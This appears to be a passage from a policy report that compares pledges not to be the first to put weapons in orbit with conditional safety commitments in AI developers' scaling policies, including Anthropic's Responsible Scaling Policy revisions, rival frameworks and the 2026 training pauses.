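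The United States and Japan tried to close that gap in the Security Council. Their draft resolution reaffirmed the treaty's ban on placing weapons of mass destruction in orbit and called on states not to develop such weapons for that purpose. In April 2024, thirteen members voted for it, China abstained, and Russia vetoed it.

Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, explained the veto to the General Assembly on 6 May. According to UN Geneva's *General Assembly debates Russia’s veto of space arms race resolution*, he objected that existing agreements already covered the draft's goal and that the draft introduced restrictions the 1967 treaty did not contain. These objections are compatible because they fit different parts of the text. The paragraph on placement repeated existing law, while the one on development went further.

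Russia proposed a much broader amendment, which called on states to prevent for all time the placement of any weapons in space and the threat or use of force there. After the amendment failed, Russia offered a similar proposal as a separate resolution. China supported it as "more balanced and comprehensive", but the Council did not adopt it either. Stewart made the usual American objections about the lack of a definition of a weapon and about weapons fired from the ground.

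The dispute continued in the General Assembly later that year. Russia tried to extend a resolution on weapons of mass destruction to "any other kinds of weapons", arguing that a text covering only nuclear and similar weapons might seem to legitimise the rest. Kuramitsu (2024), in *UN Reaffirms Outer Space Treaty*, reports that the committee rejected this amendment and a second Russian one, which called for negotiations on new, reliably verifiable agreements. The votes were 41 to 66 and 42 to 65, each with 49 abstentions. On 2 December the Assembly passed the original text by 167 votes to 4.

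Stewart thought the veto was hard to reconcile with Putin's assurance that he did not intend to put a nuclear weapon in space. She had a point, because a government with no such plan would have lost little by accepting the draft. But Russia had sought a ban on all space weapons long before the accusation, and it may have rejected the narrower text to keep pressing for the wider ban. The veto makes a Russian nuclear programme somewhat more believable, but it is far weaker evidence than a radiation reading from the satellite would be.

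In the same debate, the American delegate Robert Wood made an accusation that mattered more for the pledge. He said Russia already had several conventional anti-satellite weapons in orbit, and called its rival draft a "diplomatic façade". If he was right, and no earlier placement counts as the first, Russia had broken its promise, and the other states that had made the promise were no longer bound by it.

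### The American interceptors

The United States has never made the pledge, so it would not break it by putting weapons in orbit. But doing so could make the pledge lapse for Russia and the other countries that made it. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a missile shield, now called Golden Dome, whose plans include armed satellites that would destroy missiles in flight.

At the end of 2026 the interceptors were still prototypes. In April the Space Force had announced contracts with 12 companies, which were competing for $3.2 billion of development money. Interfax-Ukraine's *Пентагон виключив SpaceX із проєкту розробки супутників-перехоплювачів системи ПРО "Золотий купол"*, citing Bloomberg's unnamed sources, reports that by the start of December the Space Force had dropped SpaceX and at least two others after they failed the first stage, which tested components such as basic software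 and engines. Anduril, Lockheed Martin and True Anomaly were among those still competing.

ExecutiveGov's *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors* gives the schedule as it stood in August. Prototypes would begin flight tests in 2027 and later fire into target areas in space. In the final test, in 2029, an interceptor would have to detect and destroy a missile. The government could start buying the winning designs in 2030.

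Under the draft treaty's definition, the first prototype to complete an orbit would count as a weapon placed in space. That could happen as early as 2027. The prototype would pose no military threat to Russia's missile force. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) estimates that a working system would need from several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors, with regular replacements as satellites fell out of orbit. The pledge could therefore lapse years before the shield affected the military balance.

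The shield may also never work or never be finished. Interceptors in orbit account for more than $700 billion of the Congressional Budget Office's cost estimates, and El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028* calls funding the biggest risk to the timetable. The first stage, due by 2028, relies heavily on equipment the Pentagon already owns. War on the Rocks' *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* argues that the shield has no prospect of stopping a major Russian or Chinese attack in the foreseeable future. These problems would not keep the pledge in force, because an interceptor that cannot hit its target can still be a weapon in orbit.

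On 21 October 2026, Konstantin Vorontsov of the Russian Foreign Ministry said that Golden Dome would put weapons in space in the near future, RIA Novosti reported. He argued that its purpose was to let the United States use or threaten force in space, from space and against objects there. China's foreign ministry had warned in May 2025 that the project could turn space into a war zone and set off an arms race.

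Both governments could respond without putting weapons in orbit. Stein and colleagues judge that both could easily obtain highly effective countermeasures. Russia can already attack from the ground, as it showed in November 2021 when it destroyed a defunct Soviet satellite with a missile and left 1,500 pieces of trackable debris. The pledge does not cover such missiles, so Russia could use them without breaking it.

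A nuclear weapon in orbit would be a more dangerous response, though the Outer Space Treaty would still forbid it. GCSP's *Verifying the Prohibition on the Placement of Nuclear Weapons in Outer Space* (2026) reports that some experts at a May 2026 discussion in Geneva suggested Russia's reasons for wanting one might include countering space-based missile defences or quickly disabling very large groups of satellites. American plans have had this kind of influence before. FPRI's *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026) traces a change in Soviet thinking about anti-satellite warfare largely to the interceptors that President Reagan proposed in the 1980s, which the United States never deployed.

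### Why each side can say that the other was first

In September 2026 the US Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, said that the United States had enough orbital weapons to protect its troops, according to *Outer Space Must Be Weapons-Free, Russia to Champion Said Goal* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The article only paraphrases the remark, so it is unclear what kind of weapon he meant. A month later, in a speech reported by the Russian state news site Vesti, Vorontsov cited this remark and one by the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Dan Caine, about possible combat near the Moon. He called them the first open confirmation that the United States had weapons in orbit.

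Each of the following events could be the first placement if the condition beside it is true.

| Possible first placement | Condition | Who went first |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet co-orbital tests and the reported gun, 1970s | The pledge looks back before 2004 | Soviet Union |
| Object fired by Cosmos 2521, 2017 | Its makers meant it to cause damage | Russia |
| The weapons Meink mentioned, date unknown | They are weapons by the draft treaty's definition | United States, if they preceded any Russian weapon |
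| Satellites near ICEYE-X36, 2026 | They can jam or damage it | Russia, if no earlier event counts |
| First interceptor prototype, from 2027 | It completes an orbit | United States, if no earlier event counts |

An American official can point to 2017 and argue that Golden Dome would only follow Russia in putting weapons in orbit. A Russian official can reply that Cosmos 2521 was an inspection satellite and that the Americans have admitted to having weapons. Both judge the rival's satellites more strictly than their own. The public evidence favours the American account of 2017, because outsiders can check the object's speed, whereas nobody has identified the weapons Meink mentioned. It does not settle who was first overall, since those weapons could be older.

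Accusing Russia also helps the United States dismiss Russia's initiative and defend its own interceptors, although it made no promise and so doesn't need an excuse. Russia could use its own accusation to declare that its pledge no longer binds it.

So far Russia does not seem to have done so. In October 2026 it joined Belarus in a statement that criticised Golden Dome but still supported the commitment not to be first, according to Fakti.bg's *Missile race! Russia and Belarus reject weapons in space*. Vorontsov made his accusation two weeks later, on the day Russia asked other states for legal obligations to keep weapons out of space. If he believed what he said about American weapons, Russia was recommending a promise not to go first when he thought the United States already had. Perhaps Russia gains more from accusing the United States while appearing restrained than from deploying weapons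 openly.

### What tracking, inspection and openness could show

Governments have sometimes blamed verification for disagreements that had other causes. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration worried that limits on anti-satellite weapons might also restrict missile interceptors, because nobody could tell an anti-satellite weapon in orbit from an interceptor. Gleason found that this was the key reason the administration rejected the limits, but it told the public that the problem was verification. The two weapons really were hard to tell apart, and the same difficulty would now affect any attempt to exempt Golden Dome's interceptors from a ban on weapons that attack satellites.

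Tracking is the most developed method. The US military publishes the orbits of virtually all satellites but withholds some of its own, so outsiders can follow Russian military satellites more easily than American ones. Private radar companies, academic telescope networks and amateurs provide independent checks, and can detect an approach, a change of orbit or a new object. Most networks temporarily lose a satellite when it manoeuvres, and in high geosynchronous orbits the gap can last hours or even days. Better tracking would shorten the gap but would not show what a satellite carried.

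Patton and Podvig consider inspecting satellites before launch impractical and often ineffective. Companies now build satellites and load them onto rockets so fast that there is little time for inspection, and owners would fear exposing their secrets. An inspector might also mistake a jammer for a powerful communications system, a laser weapon for an experimental link to deep space, or a satellite built to ram others for one built to inspect them. After launch, an operator could change how the satellite works.

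Nuclear weapons are easier to identify because their material emits radiation. Even so, the governments that banned them from orbit in the 1960s did not require inspections. President Eisenhower had wanted verification, but American defence officials feared that inspectors would learn about their spy satellites, and the United States could not detect a warhead already in orbit. President Kennedy's advisers unanimously opposed a ban, but he overruled them. Soviet diplomats, who also disliked inspections, soon agreed to the ban. Porteous argues that modern sensors have removed the technical obstacle and that only political ones remain.

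She is probably too optimistic about the sensors. The experts in Geneva thought on-orbit inspection was "challenging but increasingly feasible" and expected no single method to be enough. An inspecting satellite could carry an instrument that detects gamma rays from a warhead without the owner's cooperation. But a detector twice as far away receives a quarter of the radiation, so it needs at least four times as long to collect the same signal. Going closer saves time but could look like the start of an attack. X-raying a satellite would need two other spacecraft lined up on either side of it, which is realistic only if the owner cooperates.

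Patton and Podvig propose that a state could show its good intentions without waiting for a treaty. Before launch, it would declare that a satellite was not meant to threaten others, and it might publish a picture or diagram of the satellite's layout. After launch, it would publish accurate tracking data and announce manoeuvres in advance, and independent observers could compare these with their own measurements. Planet and Starlink already publish the orbits of their satellites. Their report outlines an experiment in which a commercial operator would test the whole process.

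This would make surprises rarer, and a satellite that left its announced path would attract attention at once. It would be less useful for finding a hidden weapon. According to the report, outsiders could hardly verify a description of a satellite, but a state's willingness to give one is a fairly strong sign that the satellite is harmless. That seems too trusting, because a government hiding a jammer could publish a convincing diagram and an accurate orbit. The report's proposal for missiles on land avoids this problem. A state would open a silo at an agreed time so that commercial satellites could photograph the empty space inside, but the state has no comparable way to show that a satellite lacks a harmful purpose.

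Even a treaty with defined terms may not quickly settle whether a country is complying. The United States raised concerns about Russia's compliance with the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in May 2013, declared a violation in July 2014 and withdrew in August 2019. Gleason notes that American policy requires only enough verification to detect cheating in time if it might change the strategic balance. One ambiguous satellite would rarely change that balance, but under a not-first pledge a single satellite can end the restraint on everyone else.

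Gleason would therefore focus on dangerous behaviour, which tracking can often reveal, instead of identifying and counting dangerous machines. One idea from the talks of 1978 and 1979 was to forbid satellites from touching another country's satellites or changing their orbits. But that rule would have permitted the object fired in 2017, the four satellites near ICEYE-X36 and a constellation of interceptors. A government that promised not to be the first to break the rule would know much more clearly when its promise had lapsed, but only once a satellite was already under attack.

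## Reading AI developers' promises that depend on what rivals do

AI developers have no joint pledge like the one Russia promotes for space. Where their restraint depends on rivals, the condition usually appears in one company's essay or safety policy, sometimes only in a footnote or an appendix. These passages fall into three kinds:

- A promise not to lead: the company will not release a model that goes beyond what its rivals have released.
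- A permission to follow: the company will keep certain safeguards on its models, but may weaken them if a rival goes ahead without equivalent ones.
- A promise that binds only a leader: the company will hold back for safety's sake while it is clearly ahead, and may stop holding back when a rival gets close.

A promise not to lead is a pledge not to be the first to release a more capable model. A permission to follow has the same form, but it lets a developer weaken a safeguard once a rival has done so. A promise that binds a developer only while it leads fits the form less well, because it can lapse before any rival has acted. Most of the examples come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, because it has written the most on the subject and changed its position the most.

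### Holding Claude back in 2022

*Core Views on AI Safety*, an essay Anthropic published in March 2023, said the company had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of offering it to the public. It said Anthropic had since begun to release Claude because the gap between the model and the public state of the art had narrowed. It also said the company did not publish much of its research on making models more capable because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress".

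The essay describes one past decision and a general wish, and it does not commit Anthropic to treating its next model the same way. A reader could easily mistake it for a promise not to lead, because it has most of the parts of one. The act is releasing a model, the object is a model well ahead of those the public can use, and the counted parties are the developers of those public models. Anthropic decides when they have caught up.

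The decision was also looser than a strict pledge would have been. Anthropic waited for the gap to shrink rather than close, and it held back only the release. Its own researchers could use Claude throughout.

### The dispute over Claude 3

On 4 March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 and announced that the largest version outperformed its peers on most common AI tests. Some people who followed the company closely thought it had gone back on its word. Two years later, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected several of their accounts, all recollections of private conversations, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

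Ruben Bloom recalled that Anthropic employees tried to reassure him in 2022 by saying the company "commits to not push the frontier". Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said he had questioned many employees about what he saw as a broken promise not to advance the state of AI capabilities. Many disputed this, though his wording leaves it unclear whether they denied that Anthropic had made the promise or that it had broken it. Habryka conceded that the evidence is largely private and looks ambiguous from outside.

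Robert Long's more cautious summary was that Anthropic's official position did not strictly entail such a promise, but that the company gave a strong impression of one and benefited from that impression. Mowshowitz had the same impression at the time. He allows that Anthropic may never have strictly promised anything and that the message may have changed as people passed it on. But he complains that the company must have known what people believed, that some of them made career decisions because of it, and that he saw no sign of anyone correcting them.

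According to Mowshowitz, the reply was that Anthropic had never promised not to push the frontier. That is defensible on the published record. The best evidence against it comes from Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, who wrote in 2026 that "non-frontier-pushing rhetoric" had mattered more than the company's safety policy in recruiting people worried about AI. He confirms that the critics did not invent this rhetoric, though he was not describing a formal promise.

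Even if Anthropic had made the promise in the words people remember, it would have been hard to apply. "Push the frontier" might mean releasing the most capable model, or beating the previous best by a wide margin. "Push forward the state of AI capabilities" could also cover research and training that never lead to a release. If only a wide margin counted, Anthropic could have released a model slightly better than its rivals' and said it had kept its word.

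Anthropic has since become comfortable with leading. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that a company at the front can do more to pull its competitors towards safer practices. He still acknowledges the worry of 2023, writing that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He says Anthropic has tried to navigate this tension, has made mistakes in doing so, and has several times given up revenue or part of its lead.

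### When a rival's model counts as an excuse

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause training or delay release if its models reached a level before the safeguards were ready.

The policy measured danger against the risks people already faced without advanced AI. Anthropic might therefore relax its safeguards if, for example, defences against biological weapons improved. But it refused to count other companies' language models among those existing risks, to avoid a "race to the bottom". Even if a rival's model poses a danger, it wrote, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

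*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, quotes the one narrow exception, a clause that let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The example was a clearly bad actor moving so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, in a situation where AI could help to stop it. An ordinary competitor with weaker safeguards would not have qualified.

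The second version, in October 2024, made the exception much wider. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still began by calling the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. But a footnote now let Anthropic lower those safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was "on track to imminently pass" one, without equivalent protection. The rival's actions also had to pose a serious risk to the world. If Anthropic lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall danger, including its own share, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

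The footnote rests on an argument about marginal risk, which is the extra danger one company adds. If criminals can already use a rival's unguarded model to plan an attack, a second unguarded model may help them very little. The argument works for a single decision but makes that decision hard to reverse. Once two companies have dropped a safeguard, each can say that restoring its own would achieve nothing while the other's model remains available.

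The words "on track" also let Anthropic act on a forecast. Anthropic could lower its safeguards before the rival had passed the threshold. If the rival then stopped or added protection, Anthropic would have gone first.

### The clauses at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework saying that it "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer first releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to confirm rigorously that the risks had changed and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

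The public acknowledgement is the most useful of these conditions, because outsiders would learn from it that OpenAI believed the clause applied. The condition about overall risk is weaker than it sounds, since the more dangerous the rival's system is, the less any change at OpenAI adds to the total. The last condition sets a minimum for OpenAI's safeguards, but that minimum depends on the rival's safeguards. If several companies had the same clause, each could lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful company.

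In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind wrote that some safeguards do much less good unless all relevant developers use them, and that its own adoption of the framework's measures "may depend on" whether others adopt similar ones. Protecting a model from theft is an example, because a thief who fails at one company can try another that has an equally capable model. The clause sets no threshold for how many others must adopt similar measures, so Google DeepMind could invoke it whenever adoption seemed incomplete, even if no rival had done anything new.

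Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, makes the comparison with competitors without a separate clause. Its most serious category covers models that would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophes it lists. On a natural reading, a model does not uniquely enable something that people can already do with another company's model. So a rival's release could take a Meta model out of the category without Meta changing the model or announcing that it had relaxed anything. Anthropic's first policy had ruled out this effect.

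### Version 3.0 and the promise that binds a leader

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with a complete rewrite, version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic will keep its existing protections against people who want help with chemical and biological weapons, even if its competitors do not. It moved the more demanding measures, such as security strong enough to stop well-resourced state hackers, into the recommendations, which it says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally.

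An appendix sets out three commitments that depend on what competitors do. They mostly concern "highly capable" models, which the policy defined as those able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

The first applies if Anthropic has developed such a model, or is about to, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon do the same. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

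The second commitment applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that *all* competitors that have highly capable models, or are close to having them, can make strong safety arguments. Anthropic will then match or exceed their precautions, and delay if it has to. Under the third, Anthropic will make a significant effort to adopt any better safeguard a competitor has, if Anthropic could introduce it at similar or lower cost, but will not necessarily delay anything to do so.

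The leader's duty starts only with clear evidence about rivals, but a change in Anthropic's own belief is enough to end it. Both conditions depend on what competitors are *developing*, which they often keep secret, so an outsider who followed every public release still could not tell whether Anthropic was under the duty. The policy also does not define "soon" or "significant" in months.

Amodei wrote in November 2026 that the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If a rival three months behind counts as about to catch up, the clause would rarely bind Anthropic.

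No clause requires Anthropic to delay when the race is close and at least one competitor is careless. The leader's duty does not apply because nobody has a clear lead, and the duty to match does not apply because one competitor lacks a strong safety argument. Anthropic says it fears this situation most, and it relies on its own judgement there.

Another weakness of the duty to match is that two companies bound by it can each wait for the other to take precautions first. Pledges not to go first don't have this problem, because both sides hold back if they keep them. Anthropic's unilateral commitments make this kind of waiting less likely, because it has promised to keep some protections whatever happens.

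The table sets out the terms of each statement.

| Statement | Act it restrains | Counted parties | Who decides | What ends or loosens the restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's essay, 2023 | Releasing Claude far ahead of public models (a past decision, not a promise) | Developers with public models | Anthropic | The gap shrinks |
| Anthropic's policy, 2023 | Training or deploying dangerous models without the required safeguards | A "clearly bad actor" | Anthropic | An extreme emergency |
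| Anthropic's policy, 2024 | The same | Another frontier developer | Anthropic | The other developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| OpenAI's framework, 2025 | Deploying high-risk models without the required safeguards | Another frontier developer | OpenAI | The other developer releases such a model, and OpenAI's own conditions are met |
| Google DeepMind's framework, 2025 | Going without the framework's measures | Relevant developers across the field | Google DeepMind | Others do not adopt similar measures |
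| Meta's framework, 2025 | Releasing a model that uniquely enables a catastrophe | Not named | Meta | The same help is available elsewhere |
| Anthropic's policy, 2026, when it leads | Developing or deploying highly capable models without a strong safety argument | Competitors close to such a model | Anthropic | Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic's policy, 2026, when competitors are careful | Developing or deploying highly capable models with weaker precautions than theirs | All competitors with such models or close to them | Anthropic | One competitor cannot make a strong safety argument |

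In every row, the company that made the statement decides whether its condition holds. Anthropic has added the most oversight. Its chief executive and a designated official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, make the decision. But if an argument about marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, must also approve the risk report. Outside reviewers may comment in some cases, but they cannot block a decision.

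Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four more times by July 2026. Version 3.4 has the same competitor clauses, but Anthropic added a passage saying that they do not stop the company from holding back in other circumstances. Anthropic says on its policy page that it was always free to pause and that version 3.1 only made this clearer.

The company also changed the definition of "highly capable", which affects the competitor clauses even though their wording stayed the same. Version 3.1 specified that AI must double the overall pace of capabilities progress, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. Under version 3.4, a model does not meet the definition if AI tools merely keep progress steady while other sources of progress slow down.

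Anthropic may not be far from having a highly capable model as the policy defines one. In November 2026 the research nonprofit METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The estimate covers only one kind of task and uses a different starting point from the policy's, so it does not show that Anthropic has such a model.

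### The quarrel over version 3.0

Anthropic's defence starts with a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic adds in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely. It gave up its broader promise because of what it expected rivals to do. It had not needed to use the 2024 footnote, which would have obliged it to admit the danger publicly and lobby for regulation.

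Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and denied that the change was a U-turn. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that the text had always included a warning that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But he accepted that people had easily got the impression of a binding promise to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that.

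Readers disputed how clear the warning had been. One commenter on Karnofsky's post quoted an earlier description of such policies, under which a company would delay a model "if needed" until its safeguards were ready. The commenter accepted that this did not explicitly promise a unilateral pause, but thought it would be odd if it implicitly meant "unless other groups are not also delaying".

Anthropic's employees had sometimes described the policy less carefully than it was written. When a critic complained that the first policy didn't make clear when the company would pause, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read it. He later said he had meant only that the conditions were clear, not that they would never change. Habryka recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the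 company like a sailor tied to a mast.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh asked when Anthropic had decided that its commitments held only in favourable conditions, since commitments are meant to hold when conditions are bad. He argued that the company had used the firmer version of its commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit, and to argue for voluntary measures when governments were more willing to regulate. Thomas answered that there was no single moment of decision, but that staff could see early discussion of something like version 3.0 in January 2025.

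That date is awkward for Anthropic because, four months later, version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened with the public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The change had been discussed but not yet decided, and Mowshowitz confirmed that the board approved the new policy only shortly before its release. Still, outsiders were relying on a commitment that people inside the company were already thinking of replacing. Thomas agreed that the earlier presentation had been much more "ironclad" than was justified, and included himself among those who had shown poor judgement.

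Most of the critics did not want Anthropic to keep the old policy. Habryka called it unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he also thought people should hold the company accountable for breaking a promise. Mowshowitz also preferred changing the policy openly to breaking it quietly. But he expects "you should see the other guy" to become an excuse for almost any release. In his reading, Anthropic is now willing to reach dangerous thresholds first unless other companies have committed not to.

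That reading goes too far if Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model, because the new policy would then require it to delay until it had a strong safety argument. The reading is fair for a close race, where the policy would let Anthropic go first and the danger it added might not be small. The 2024 footnote at least required that a rival had passed the threshold or was about to pass it.

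Williams and Freund describe this as a change of starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors lacked them. Under the new one, it begins with weaker requirements and strengthens them if competitors are careful or if it has a clear lead. The two policies would have the same result if everyone had perfect information about the others. But when Anthropic is unsure what its rivals are doing, the new policy leaves the weaker requirements in place, whereas the old one would have kept the strong safeguards.

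Their first reaction was negative, but they came to see the change more favourably. They had never thought a pause was likely, and the footnote had already made the promise conditional. If Anthropic had kept the promise and relied on the footnote, it would have had a reason to argue that its extra risk was small even when it wasn't. They also value the regular risk reports that version 3.0 introduced, which cover some models in internal use as well as released ones. Their main worry is that other companies will cite Anthropic to justify weakening their own policies, without becoming more open in exchange.

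Chris Painter of METR worried that a series of judgements, unlike a fixed threshold, may let danger grow gradually without any single moment that sets off an alarm and forces a decision. He saw the rewrite as evidence that methods for assessing risk were not keeping up with the models.

Another objection is that if the obstacle is rivals' unwillingness to slow down, as Anthropic says, the company should be pressing hard for rules that would make them. Williams and Freund thought in March 2026 that it was doing less than this reasoning required. Amodei's November essay partly answers the objection by proposing legislation that would slow all frontier developers.

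### Whether the pauses of 2026 depended on rivals

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. The company had also pushed back the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the pause in releases was meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development.

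Going by the stated reasons, none of these steps depended on what rivals did. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says that Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model acts as its developers intend, and that no incident prompted the delay. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reports that Anthropic will prolong the delay if, in January, it is still unhappy with its progress on safety and security. The extension depends on Anthropic's own progress, and a rival's release would not end the delay.

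Amodei mentions rivals only to explain how much Anthropic gave up by waiting. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because the American companies are so close together. That closeness also means the leader's clause probably did not require the delay, as Anthropic could hardly have had clear evidence that no competitor would soon catch up. The company was using the freedom to pause that it had spelled out in April.

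In his post on version 3.0, Mowshowitz promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost. A six-week delay is a modest test of that promise. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, so investors did not seem to think the cost was serious, but a single day's trading is weak evidence of how many customers or how much research progress Anthropic will lose.

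Amodei still rejects a general halt to AI development, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He has two other reasons that do not depend on what others do, the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Taken literally, this promise has no exception for rivals, which seems to conflict with the policy's warning that a lone pause could make the world less safe. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz complains that Amodei does not explain how the company would find out it was wrong. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it.

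Anthropic will now wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help improve future models. In the same essay, Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic probably chose a shorter wait because it thinks a longer one would put it too far behind competitors, who are free not to wait at all. Amodei says the company may lengthen its wait over time.

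## Deciding which lessons carry over to AI releases

Researchers who look to arms control for lessons about AI have mostly studied treaties, inspection agencies and deterrence. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history, and none of the lessons in the review comes from a pledge not to be first. Any lessons for AI developers from Israel's and Russia's promises are therefore mostly inferences.

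### What the published comparisons claim

The usual argument for comparing AI with nuclear technology is that both can do great good and great harm, and both affect the balance of power. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), a position paper, takes nuclear arms control as its main model because the dangers are of a similar size and AI researchers already share some intuitions about deterrence, though it concedes that no historical analogy fits AI perfectly. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the NPT and the chemical weapons treaty the strongest precedents for AI rules with enforceable commitments, inspections and international oversight. A pledge not to be first usually has none of these features, so the NPT's record doesn't support making one.

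Critics reply that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware, while AI is software with uses across the economy. Private companies build it, it changes quickly, and outsiders can hardly monitor it. Governments also don't agree about its dangers the way they agreed about the bomb's after Hiroshima. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that a comparison can be useful even when a policy would not transfer, because finding out why the policy would fail is also a lesson. That is fair as long as the explanation goes beyond saying that AI is different.

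Ord points out that nobody can rerun history to see what would have happened otherwise, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn that lessons from the early nuclear age rest on a single case. This report has two cases, Israel and Russia, which is only slightly better.

### What a promise about release leaves free

Israel's promise, as Rabin defined it, left the country free to build an arsenal in secret. Similarly, a developer that promises not to release the most capable model could still train a better one and use it inside the company, as Anthropic used the first Claude before releasing it. This similarity carries over better than any other from the arms-control pledges to a pledge about releases.

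The hidden capability matters more in AI, however. A warhead in storage could be stolen or explode by accident, but otherwise it does nothing until a government decides to use it. A developer can put an unreleased model to work at once, for example on designing the next model. A model that behaves in ways its developer did not intend could do damage before it is released. Thieves could also steal the model by copying its weights, the numbers that make it up.

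Some of the writers Hatz reviews want regulators to monitor AI systems during development and testing as well as deployment. A pledge about release covers only deployment outside the company, so the company would need to make a separate promise about internal use, just as Israel would have needed to make one about possession.

Israel also gained by hiding its weapons, whereas AI companies earn money by selling access to their models. This makes a breach easier to detect, since a company can hardly sell a model to the public in secret. But a developer that holds back its best model loses sales for as long as it waits, while Israel gave up little that it seems to have wanted, so the developer is likely to face stronger pressure to drop the promise.

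This difference would shrink if a developer came to gain more from using its best model for its own research than from selling it. Much like Israel, it would give up little by making its promise and would have a good reason to keep quiet.

### A frontier that keeps moving

The nuclear and space pledges are each meant to keep anyone from taking a particular step, so they lose their purpose once another party takes it. Ford joked that since Russia had already put weapons in orbit, everyone else could sign its pledge "with complete equanimity" and carry on arming.

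In AI, rivals have already released powerful models and keep releasing better ones. A pledge not to surpass those models never ends outright, because each rival release raises the pledge's limit without removing it.

Suppose that developers agree on a test and that the best released model scores 100. If all of them make the pledge and keep it strictly, no released model will ever score more than 100. Two kept pledges produce the same stalemate in arms control, except that the parties stop at zero instead of 100. But if one developer doesn't make the pledge and improves its released models by 2 points a month, the pledge allows the others to release models that score 124 a year later. They still can't release a higher-scoring model before the outsider does, but the pledge sets no upper limit on their scores.

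The level can also rise when everybody has made the pledge. No test measures capability exactly, so a workable pledge would probably treat models within some margin as equal. With a margin of 2 points, one company could release a model that scores 102, a second could then release one that scores 104, and so on. If the starting level is *f* and the margin is *m*, the frontier can reach

*f* + *nm*

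after *n* releases, and every company will have kept its word. Twelve releases would again take the frontier from 100 to 124. The climb would be quickest among companies that are close together, which a model by Stafford and colleagues, also in Hatz's review, identifies as a particularly dangerous situation. A fixed ceiling would stop the climb, but a promise to stay below a fixed ceiling is unconditional and has nothing to do with who goes first.

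The moving frontier also affects who would want such a pledge. A follower could catch up while the leader waited, so the follower would lose little by signing, but the leader could lose its whole advantage. The Baruch Plan, an early American proposal for international control of atomic energy, had the opposite problem. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues conclude from its failure that rivals will not think a proposal fair if it locks in one country's lead. A release-based pledge avoids that objection only by asking the most of the leading company, which can most easily refuse.

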